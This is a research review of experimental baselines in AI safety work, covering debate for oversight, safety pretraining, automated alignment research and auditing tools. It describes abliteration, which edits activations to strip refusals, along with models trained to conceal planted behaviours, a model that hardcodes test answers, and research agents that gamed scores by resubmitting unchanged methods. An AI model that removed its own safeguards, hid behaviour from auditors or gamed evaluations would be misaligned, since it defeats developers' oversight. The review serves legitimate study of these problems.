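Du and colleagues compared debate with a vote among three answers, one from each agent. Two rounds of debate score 0.5 points higher than this vote. But the debate generates nine answers, and a vote among nine scores 5.2 points higher than the debate. Adding six answers to the vote therefore raises the score by 5.7 points, while using six for debate raises it by 0.5.

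Extra information can enter unnoticed in the same way. Huang and colleagues re-examined a task in which a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't make clear that all of them were required, but the later feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. With these prompts, self-correction raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt stated the requirement, the model included 81.8% without any correction, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. CourtGuard's policies could likewise produce gains that appear to come from debate.

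The 2023 result comes from GPT-3.5, but newer tests mostly agree with it. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), small models debated in groups of three for three rounds. They beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and 5.7 on common-sense questions. But a majority vote over nine independent answers, which used the same budget, did at least as well as debate. Debate did correct errors, since more answers in the transcripts changed from wrong to right than the reverse.

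Even that comparison gives debate an advantage, because the two methods matched only in the amount of text they generated. But debaters have to reread each other's arguments, so debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Uncounted computation can also make tools that search a model for hidden behaviour look more effective than they are.

In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), groups of ten identical small models either read each other's reasoning, corrected their own answers alone, or read reasoning from unrelated problems as a placebo for the added text. Correcting answers alone consistently gave a better balance of cost and accuracy than debate. Debaters often adopted the majority's answer uncritically, and the final vote sometimes discarded a correct answer that one of them had found.

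*More Agents, More Samples, or More Thinking?* (2026) reports a wider comparison. Across 96 comparisons in which single models and multi-agent systems used the same number of thinking tokens, single models scored 0.7 points higher on average, and multi-agent systems led in a third. In a separate set of 107 comparisons, multi-agent systems did better than a single answer in 42% of cases, but better than a vote of five in only 25%. The 25% figure is somewhat unfair to multi-agent systems, because it compares them with the best of several voting results.

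In a few tests, debate has done slightly better than voting at roughly matched computation. Llama-3.1-70B answered 13 more of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly (1.3 points) with debate than with a vote. In *MADIAVE* (2025), which tests whether models can infer unstated attributes of products, debate scored 87.91%, a vote 86.69% and a single answer 85.68%. Debate and voting both used ten calls to GPT-4o, though the debate calls again included more text. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found a slight average advantage for debate over voting, with many individual wins and losses that largely cancelled out.

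### When the judge knows less than the debaters

A majority vote is less useful for oversight, because a judge who can't solve a problem may give the same wrong answer every time. Oversight experiments instead compare debate with other kinds of help, such as consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The experimenters assign the adviser's answer, which is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline in 2023, and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes it as the usual standard in earlier debate experiments.

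*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) mainly tested debate on reading-comprehension questions. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge saw only the quotations they chose. The judge did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. But without help, the judge had to answer questions about a text it had never seen. In limited tests with nothing hidden from the judge, debate did no better than a model answering alone, although the judge in those tests was the same model as the debaters.

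*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and the adviser, and four models served as judges. The table compares debate with each baseline. For the last row, one debater also chose its own side.

| Baseline | Judge can't see the article | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
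|---|---|---|
| Adviser with an assigned side | Debate better | Debate better |
| Judge alone | Debate better, except with the weakest judge | Debate better with one judge, worse with two, no significant difference with one |
| Judge who reads the article | Debate worse | Not applicable |
| Adviser who chooses a side | Debate worse | About equal with the strongest judge, debate worse with weaker ones |

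The same debates therefore look like a success or a failure depending on the baseline. If the judge lacks the article, debate passes on some of its contents, but giving the judge the article works better. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate failed to help two judges, one as strong as the debaters and the other probably too weak to follow them. Kenton and colleagues found a small benefit or none for the two judges of intermediate strength.

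### How often the adviser is wrong

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time. A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let p be the share of questions on which the adviser defends the correct answer, a the judge's accuracy on those questions, and b the judge's accuracy on the rest. The judge's overall accuracy is

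accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b

As an invented example, suppose a judge with one adviser answers correctly 95% of the time when the adviser argues for the right answer (a) and 10% of the time when the adviser argues for the wrong one (b), because the judge believes almost anything it hears. In a debate where one side takes the adviser's position, the judge is more sceptical, so a falls to 85% and b rises to 45%. If the adviser argues for the right answer half the time (p = 50%), the judge's overall accuracy is 65% with debate and 52.5% with the adviser alone. If p is 84%, accuracy is about 79% with debate and 81% with the adviser alone. The two are equally accurate when p is about 78%.

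In the experiments, Gemini chose the correct answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images. A judge who always agreed with Gemini would be equally accurate. The questions Gemini got wrong were probably harder than average, which lowers b further.

Higher average accuracy doesn't make the freely choosing adviser safer, because judges in Kenton and colleagues' study were equally convinced by it whether it was right or wrong. Training on their verdicts could therefore reinforce its mistakes. Judges did slightly worse with debate than with the adviser when the model chose correctly, but much better when it chose incorrectly. A developer who fears that a capable model will mislead its supervisor should care most about judges' accuracy when the model is wrong, where debate has a clear advantage.

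Using two advisers is another useful baseline because it supplies more arguments without a debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that this was the strongest baseline in an earlier study that trained models to debate.

### A critic against an adviser who chooses freely

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests debate in which no information is hidden and no model is forced to defend a position. A proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic, which is the same model, then decides whether it agrees and argues its case. A weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline omits the critic.

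The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The table gives the change in macro-F1, a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |
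| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |

Of the five changes, only the three large gains are statistically significant. In the three successful pairings, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed work.

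A simpler prompt for the judge cut the first gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the score without a critic rose while the score with one hardly changed. About half of the original gain came from a prompt that worked poorly for the baseline. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the puzzle tests with the simpler prompt.

They also checked whether the critic helped only by adding computation. A second adviser in place of the critic raised the score by only 2.1 points for the first pairing, which was not significant, and lowered it by 5.6 points for the second. These tests are preliminary and none used the puzzles, so the control covers only one of the three successful pairings.

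Later rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, the judge's verdicts after seeing only the opening statements matched those after a full debate 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. A developer labelling answers can apparently save money by using one independent critique and no rebuttals. Rebuttals might still be useful for training debaters, but neither experiment trained any.

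The critic helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. With gpt-oss, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, so on these tests a developer could have skipped the judge and used the critic's verdict. The judge matters when the critic may be dishonest, and an experiment with honest critics can't measure that benefit.

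Opposition between the models may not be what helps the judge either. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 with a format in which the two models work through their disagreement together. Cooperation helped the weakest judges more than debate did, by 6.3% on average, while debate did better for two stronger levels of judge, by 3.7% and 2.8%. Since oversight is mainly for judges much weaker than the models they supervise, the result for the weakest judges counts against debate.

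A judge's opinion before the debate is another baseline. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded these opinions to separate the effect of a debate from what judges already knew. Human judges became more accurate after a debate, but their accuracy stayed about the same after consulting a single adviser (51.25% before and 48.75% after). Results for AI judges varied. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant. Experiments that use a weak model in place of a human supervisor may therefore underestimate how much debate helps people.

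## Safety training: which ingredient of the data matters

A developer can switch off a prompt, a module or a debate and immediately retest the same model, but removing an ingredient from the training data requires training another model. The ablation then compares two separately trained models, which may differ for reasons unrelated to the ingredient.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. In instruction tuning, it learns from example conversations, some of which show an assistant refusing harmful requests. Someone may later fine-tune it for a narrower task, such as solving math problems. Safety data can go into any of these stages.

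### Safety data in pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, added safety data at the first stage. They pretrained several versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and published the saved models, known as checkpoints. Classifiers scored each web text for harm from 0 to 5, and the versions differ in how they treat the texts that scored above 0:

- Filtering removes all of them.
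- Rephrasing puts texts with scores of 1 to 3 back in a safer form, written by another model. One page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
- Refusal dialogues turn texts with scores of 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why.
- Moral education turns those dialogues into articles about the ethical point.
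- Harm tags are a special marker inserted at random positions in unsafe text. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure can discard wordings that the marker would be likely to follow.

Maini and colleagues then instruction-tuned all versions on data that included refusals, fine-tuned them on the GSM8K mathematics problems, and measured the attack success rate.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
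|---|---|
| Raw | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 43.8% |
| + rephrased text | 33.6% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |
| + harm tags | about 8% |

As with *SafeMind*'s modules, the gain from each ingredient depends on which others are already present. Moral education added 5.1 points, the smallest improvement in the table, although Maini and colleagues say it brought the largest. The moral education articles come from the refusal dialogues, so the two probably overlap, and moral education might have brought a larger gain if it had been added first.

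The stage of testing matters as much as the order. Before instruction tuning, the attack success rate was 44% for the raw model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After instruction tuning, all the models looked similar and few attacks succeeded. The difference returned after fine-tuning on mathematics data that contained nothing about safety. Testing only after instruction tuning would have made the pretraining data look irrelevant.

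An ingredient's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of changing the amount of other data. The released checkpoints are all labeled "600B", for 600 billion tokens of training. With a fixed total, every refusal dialogue replaces some other text, and the filtered model is trained on more safe text as well as less unsafe text. If the total shrank instead, the filtered model would get less training.

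A matched-data control replaces the ingredient with the same amount of similar text that lacks its supposed active content. For the refusal dialogues, this could be conversations in which the assistant answers harmless questions, since practice with the dialogue format may itself help. For the rephrased text, it could be safe pages that the same model has rewritten. Maini and colleagues ran neither control. In fine-tuning, a researcher can sometimes leave the data unchanged and block a concept inside the model instead.

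### Six checkpoints under an activation edit

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether the safety of these checkpoints survives a deliberate attack. Abliteration is a way to stop an open model refusing requests without retraining it. The attacker records activations on a few harmful and harmless prompts, computes a direction v that is supposed to represent refusal, and removes it from the activations h while the model runs:

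h̃ = h − α⟨h, v⟩v

The inner product ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h extends along v, and α sets how much of that component to remove. If refusals depend on this one direction, the edited model stops refusing.

Agnihotri and colleagues sent 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to six checkpoints and four other open models, before and after the edit. GPT-5 judged whether each response was a refusal. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout. The table shows the results for harmful prompts.

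| Checkpoint | Effect of the edit | Difference from a simpler checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Loses refusals | |
| Filtered | Loses refusals | Filtering |
| Filtered + rephrased | Refuses most before the edit, then loses many refusals | Rephrased text |
| Filtered + rephrased + tags | Small loss | Tags |
| Filtered + rephrased + refusal dialogues | Smaller loss than with rephrased text alone | Refusal dialogues |
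| All of these | Smallest loss | Tags or refusal dialogues, and the instruction tuning |

Each of the first four differences comes close to isolating one ingredient, though adding that ingredient also displaces other text. The comparison for tags needs some caution. Maini and colleagues describe adding tagged examples to the instruction tuning of tagged models, but the released checkpoint with tags and no refusal dialogues has the same tuning label, "v4", as the untagged checkpoints, so it may not have received those examples.

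The last four checkpoints would form a factorial design, with tags and refusal dialogues each present or absent, but the combined checkpoint has the tuning label "v9" rather than "v4". Its advantage could come from combining the ingredients or from the different tuning, and an interaction calculated from the four checkpoints would include both effects. Applying the v4 tuning to the combined model would separate the two effects without new pretraining.

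Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that "refusal-only" training is the most fragile, but no checkpoint combined raw data with refusal dialogues. The raw checkpoint is the closest, since it learned to refuse only in instruction tuning, and it did lose refusals. But in the one comparison that adds refusal dialogues, they made the model more robust. The results support the narrower conclusion that rephrased text without tags or refusal dialogues gives little protection against this edit. The model trained that way also had the most refusals to lose, so a large loss doesn't mean that it ended up less safe than the raw model.

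The edit also lacks a control. According to their description, Agnihotri and colleagues subtracted the average of each group of prompts before looking for the main direction of variation. This removes the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which is usually used to find a refusal direction. The direction they found is therefore the one along which prompts of the same kind vary most, and it may have little to do with refusal. Removing a random direction as a control would show how many refusals a model loses from any disturbance of this size.

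A model can also keep refusing because the attack was poor. Qwen3, which was not part of the Safety Pretraining project, lost none of its refusals. A determined attacker would try other layers and ways of computing v, so a fair test of robustness would try several edits on each checkpoint and use the most successful one.

Agnihotri and colleagues reported no error bars and gave the reason as "Too expensive". Repeating the pretraining would be too expensive, but an error bar for the choice of prompts needs only the verdicts they already had, which cost about $5 in total. With 50 prompts, a checkpoint must lose at least six refusals, even if it gains none, for the loss to be significant at the usual threshold. Showing that one checkpoint loses more refusals than another requires an even larger difference.

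### The same examples without retrieval

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can run more controls. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, trained models to look up safety rules only when a request seems to need them. The model can call a tool that searches 107 rules, read the results and then decide whether to answer. In training, the model first imitates about 3,400 worked examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for answering safely and for not refusing harmless requests.

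The table gives average results for Qwen3-4B. STAR-1-mix is a competing set of training examples in which the reasoning cites safety rules without a lookup.

| | Safe responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.7% | 6.0% |
| With the tool, untrained | 92.8% | 23.4% |
| + imitation | 96.0% | 16.3% |
| + reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 6.0% |
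| STAR-1-mix, no tool | 83.1% | 18.2% |

The complete method looks far better than STAR-1-mix, but it also included reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-Guard both supplied the safety rewards and scored the tests. About 80% of the final drop in needless refusals comes from one of five tests, OR-Bench-Hard, where the rate fell from 47% to 6%, and the harmless training prompts came from the same benchmark family. With imitation alone, the method beats STAR-1-mix by 13 points on safety but only 2 points on needless refusals.

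Wang and colleagues built a control for the possibility that their examples were simply better. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite the examples without the retrieval steps, replacing a plan to look up the rules with phrases such as "According to my safety guidelines". They trained a model on the rewritten examples and then applied reinforcement learning. They trained another version with reinforcement learning alone, without the examples or the tool.

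Reinforcement learning alone left a safety gap of more than 10 points at all three model sizes. The version with rewritten examples scored lowest on general reasoning of the four versions compared, the only weakness Wang and colleagues name. They infer that keeping the rules outside the model protects its reasoning.

The rewritten data match the originals in topic and in the proportions of each kind of request, but several other things changed:

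- Wang and colleagues drew a new sample of prompts instead of reusing the same ones.
- They had split each retrieval example into two training samples, which turned 3,429 prompts into 5,878 samples. The same number of rewritten examples would give 42% fewer samples per pass.
- The rewritten examples went through an extra round of paraphrasing.
- Reinforcement learning no longer penalised faulty searches or invented search results, because there was no tool.
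- During testing, only the original version could consult the rules.

The control therefore rules out the topics of the examples as the whole explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. STAR-1-mix also puts rules into the training text, yet it scored higher on reasoning than the complete method at all three sizes, which is a reason to doubt the explanation about reasoning. The paraphrasing or the smaller number of samples may have caused some of the damage.

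A more closely matched comparison would use the same prompts for both sets, paraphrase both and equalise the number of training samples. Researchers could also keep the tool but have it return irrelevant rules, as a placebo that preserves the pause and the added text. The version with reinforcement learning alone lacks both the examples and the tool used in the complete method. Applying reinforcement learning to the untrained model with the tool would help separate the effects of the two.

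### Training methods found by AI agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent the training methods. Each team of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy (flattering or giving in to the user). An agent proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A method's score on each test is how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance it closes. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method scores zero if it fails to improve the model on even one test.

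Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with three main baselines.

| Baseline | Matched | Not matched |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Tests | Any training |
| Researchers' ideas, one attempt each | Tests, target model, rules | Number of attempts, feedback |
| Agents that start from a researcher's idea | Tests, target model, rules, attempts, feedback | |

For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a separate test that the agents never saw. This is good evidence that the gains are more than luck on the original tests. The evidence that the training left other abilities intact is weaker. A method failed that check only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points, and instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods.

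For the second baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw a result or had a chance to revise, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods per failure. At 30 minutes each, those methods took up to 75 hours of computing per failure, compared with about 6 hours per failure to train every human idea with three seeds.

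Choosing the best of many noisy scores also inflates the winning score. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the highest score would be about 8 points above the average by chance. The best of four equally good human ideas, each averaged over three runs, would be only about 2 points above their average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. It would be fairer to compare the human ideas with each agent's first attempt, which is already in the logs.

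The human and agent ideas may not differ much. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' winner both work mainly by training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The agents' advantage may have come from tuning the details, as with the network designs that Melis and colleagues re-examined.

The third baseline is much better matched. Chen and colleagues launched 30 searches that began with a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. In a test on jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals), they ran seven teams with no human idea, seven with one shared idea and seven with five different ideas. The five ideas made the search more varied at first, but the added variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better. Starting with human ideas therefore seems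 to add little when the agents can make 150 attempts, though it might still matter in a search with only a few.

### The objective and the data

A training method combines data with an objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. Chen and colleagues repeated the search for sycophancy with restrictions on the data and on the objective. Self-distillation, in the third row, trains a model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, such as a copy that answers without pressure from the user.

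| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Standard fine-tuning and self-distillation, any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method and data | 26.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters and the data do not. With free choice of data, allowing self-distillation added 14.2 points. With standard fine-tuning, free choice of data added nothing. But they did not run a search that allowed self-distillation but only public data. If that search had reached only 6%, free choice of data would add about 13 points when self-distillation was allowed, and the two would work only together. Chen and colleagues suggest that data written by the model help only with a suitable objective.

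### Seeds, costs and later training

Each row of that table also comes from a single search, and results vary a great deal between searches. In another ablation, on sycophancy, the full system closed 23.3% of the gap. It closed 17.1% without the forum where agents share results, and 29.4% without internet access but with a stored literature review. Taken literally, these results mean that removing the forum lowered performance by about 6 points and replacing internet access with the stored review raised it by about the same amount. Chen and colleagues say that repeating a condition changed the result by more than these differences, and call the ranking suggestive. If repeated searches have a standard deviation of 6 points, detecting a 6-point effect with 80% probability takes about 17 searches per condition. At roughly $4 per agent-hour, each full search costs up to $960 before computing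 costs.

Results also vary between training runs, because the random seed can change the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. The agents exploited this by resubmitting unchanged methods in the hope of a higher score by luck. These resubmissions made up 26 of the 39 methods that a monitor caught cheating, and one of them reached the top three for the failure it was meant to fix. Retraining the leading methods with new seeds before choosing a winner would remove most of this advantage.

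Pretraining with even a few seeds takes a lot of compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training one of the SmolLM2 versions takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 4,000 hours on a single H100 chip. Testing all 16 combinations of rephrased text, refusal dialogues, moral education and tags with five seeds each would take 80 such runs. Researchers could use less compute by repeating only the two versions whose difference matters most to the decision, and using smaller models to look for interactions.

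Repeating the later stages takes far less compute. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Maini and colleagues' fine-tuning on mathematics shows why this matters. Testing every version before and after the same round of ordinary fine-tuning would show which gains a developer can expect to keep.

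## Tools for finding hidden behaviour in models

Researchers also use fine-tuning to plant unwanted behaviours in models so that they can test alignment auditing, the search for behaviours that a model's developer did not intend. Because they planted the behaviour, they know what the auditor should find. An auditor may be a person or an AI agent, and usually has several tools, such as unusual ways of prompting the model or ways of reading its activations. Researchers can test whether a tool helps by running the same audit with and without it.

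Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 56 models in *AuditBench*. After first publishing the results in February 2026, they found a fault in some of the models, retrained them and repeated every experiment. The success rates below are the corrected ones unless stated otherwise.

### The models and the investigator

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways:

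- **Transcripts:** the model trains on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents:** the model trains on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked. According to the *AuditBench* announcement, models trained on documents did so on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on transcripts did so on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained the models to conceal the behaviour, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate answers with the confessions edited out. KTO, a method that learns from both good and bad examples, also penalises the original confessions, and it produced models that confessed less. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of concealing it gives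 four models per behaviour.

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. By default, it can set system prompts for the target model and converse with it. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. The audit succeeds if another model judges that any of these guesses captures the planted behaviour.

The add-one-in comparison has 13 configurations. The baseline is the default agent, which can only chat with the model, and the other 12 each add one tool or set of tools. Each configuration ran 896 audits, 16 on each model.

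| Configuration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| + prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| + prefilling with an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| + user sampling with an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| + text completion with an auxiliary model | 58.0% |
| + ready-made audit transcripts | 30.9% |
| + honesty steering | 22.3% |

Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the target's answer. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue raw text outside the chat format. The ready-made transcripts come from Petri, an automated auditing program. Honesty steering adds a steering vector meant to make the target more honest.

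The other four tools also work on activations. One uses a steering vector computed from prefilled confessions, and another lists the active features of a sparse autoencoder. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the words they make most likely, and an activation oracle is a model trained to describe activations in plain language. Tools that need access to activations are called white-box, and the rest are called black-box.

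For these 56 models, the difference between two configurations has a standard error of at most about 2.4 points. The simple sampling tools therefore had no detectable effect, while honesty steering clearly made results worse.

### What the auxiliary model contributes

In the three most successful configurations, an auxiliary model, also Claude Haiku 4.5, writes 20 or 100 varied prompts each time the agent calls the tool. The target responds to all of them, and the agent receives the whole list. The simple tools serve as an ablation of the auxiliary model because they offer the same sampling techniques but leave the agent to write each prompt. Removing the auxiliary model lowers performance by 17 to 23 points, which is the entire gain over chat.

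The sampling techniques may still contribute something, because nobody tested a version in which the auxiliary model writes ordinary chat messages in bulk, which a factorial design would include. If that version had succeeded 50% of the time (an invented figure), text completion would add 8 points and prefilling less than 2. If it had stayed near 36%, the technique and the auxiliary model would work only together.

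The auxiliary model's instructions for prefilling also recommend formats such as diary entries and debug logs, and suggest ending the prefill just before the sensitive point. Giving the agent the same advice with the simple tool would show how much of the gain comes from the advice.

The budgets also don't match. The 25,000-token limit covers only what the agent writes, not the auxiliary model's prompts or the target's responses. One call with 100 prompts can return 12,800 tokens of responses. If a prompt takes 50 tokens (another invented figure), an agent writing the same 100 prompts itself would use a fifth of its allowance. The comparison therefore holds the agent's own writing constant, while the number of target responses it sees varies widely.

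The difference in the number of responses hardly matters to a developer who wants to catch hidden behaviours and can afford the calls, but it does matter when crediting the auxiliary model's ideas with the result, because the extra responses alone might have been enough. Letting the simple tool return 100 responses to a prompt that the agent wrote would match the volume without the auxiliary model's variety.

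The Petri result suggests that a large number of conversations is not enough on its own to uncover hidden behaviour. Petri held about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model and gave the agent the 50 that scored highest for strange or worrying behaviour. The agent still did worse than it did with chat alone. But most of Petri's standard scenarios give the model a chance to commit sabotage, and sabotage has little to do with the 14 planted behaviours.

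### Tools that work alone but don't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator agent, by running each one on fixed inputs. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read all the outputs at once and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a judge model that knew the behaviour decided whether each output pointed towards it. Some tools produced good evidence in these tests but did not make the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

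Part of the gap follows from the choice of baseline. Testing a tool alone counts all the evidence it reveals, while adding it to the agent measures only what the agent would have missed in ordinary chat. The chat-only agent identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 audits, so even a perfect tool could add only four successes. The inputs also differed, since the standalone test of the sparse autoencoder used a single prompt, "What is your goal?", and the agent received features from 50 prompts.

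Sheshadri and colleagues give three other reasons. Agents often fail to use a tool that would help them. In two-thirds of the audits that offered simple text completion, the agent never called it. The success rate with simple text completion therefore measures the effect of offering the tool, just as an "intention-to-treat" analysis measures the effect of prescribing a drug by including patients who don't take it. That is the right figure for a developer who will use this agent, but it is poor evidence about what text completion can reveal. Agents also used prefilling badly, often starting the target's answer with words it would probably have said anyway.

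A noisy tool can distract the agent from work it would otherwise do well. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as chat-only agents, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up Petri's suggestions. They found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone, but found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37, down from 60. Honesty steering made some models report faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Petri transcripts from an ordinary Llama model would be a good placebo, because any drop in performance they caused would have to come from distraction.

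The remaining difficulty is turning evidence into the right guess. One model cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding test answers. For this model, the sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The judge in the standalone test had an easier task because it already had the answer and only had to recognise a clue.

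All three problems depend on the agent as well as the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help, in which case the auxiliary model's gain of 17 to 23 points would shrink even with the same tools.

### Results that depend on how the behaviour was planted

The five white-box tools had very different effects on the four groups of models. The table gives their average success rate minus that of the chat-only agent, in percentage points.

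| | Concealed with SFT | Concealed with KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Planted with documents | +6.7 (from 40.2% to 46.9%) | −3.5 |
| Planted with transcripts | Less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

The effect of white-box tools, averaged over all four groups, is within half a point of zero. Testing only the top-left group would have suggested that the tools help, while testing only the KTO models would have suggested slight harm. The harm is less certain than the benefit, because each difference has a standard error of up to 3.7 points and all five tools are compared with the same chat-only audits.

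Averaging over tools hides as much variation as averaging over models. In the top-left group, honesty steering scored 11 points below chat, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 11 points above chat.

The best black-box tool, text completion with the auxiliary model, also succeeded mostly on document-trained models. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits when these models were concealed with SFT and 82.6% when they were concealed with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the transcript-trained models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when asked to continue a document, so the tool may be detecting the training method as much as the behaviour.

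A weak baseline can also make a tool look unusually effective when it isn't. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the chat-only agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits. Adding the sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, but activation oracles reached 14 and two of the tools with an auxiliary model reached 15. For the models that favoured Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. User sampling with the auxiliary model succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of the SFT versions, because the targets wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

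The fault in the original models could have biased the comparison in the same way. About 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been, so the models sometimes invented a reply from the user, which is where user sampling looks for information. However, the main ranking stayed the same after the correction. In the earlier results, the chat-only agent succeeded about 37% of the time, and text completion and user sampling with the auxiliary model were already the best tools, at over 50%.

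The groups may also differ in how strongly the models show the planted behaviour, which AuditBench did not equalise. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training until the versions showed each behaviour about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one behaviour to another. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

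Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 of these small models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A tool may therefore fail because training damaged the model rather than because the behaviour is well hidden. They list AuditBench among the projects that measured only the strength of the planted behaviour. AuditBench's revised version adds a check of three retrained models, which kept 95.4% of the original Llama's score on instruction-following tests.

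Planted behaviours may not be good substitutes for ones that arise naturally. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that nobody had planted and found their causes by editing the prompts. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". An agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a third tool that describes activations in words than with the transcript alone.

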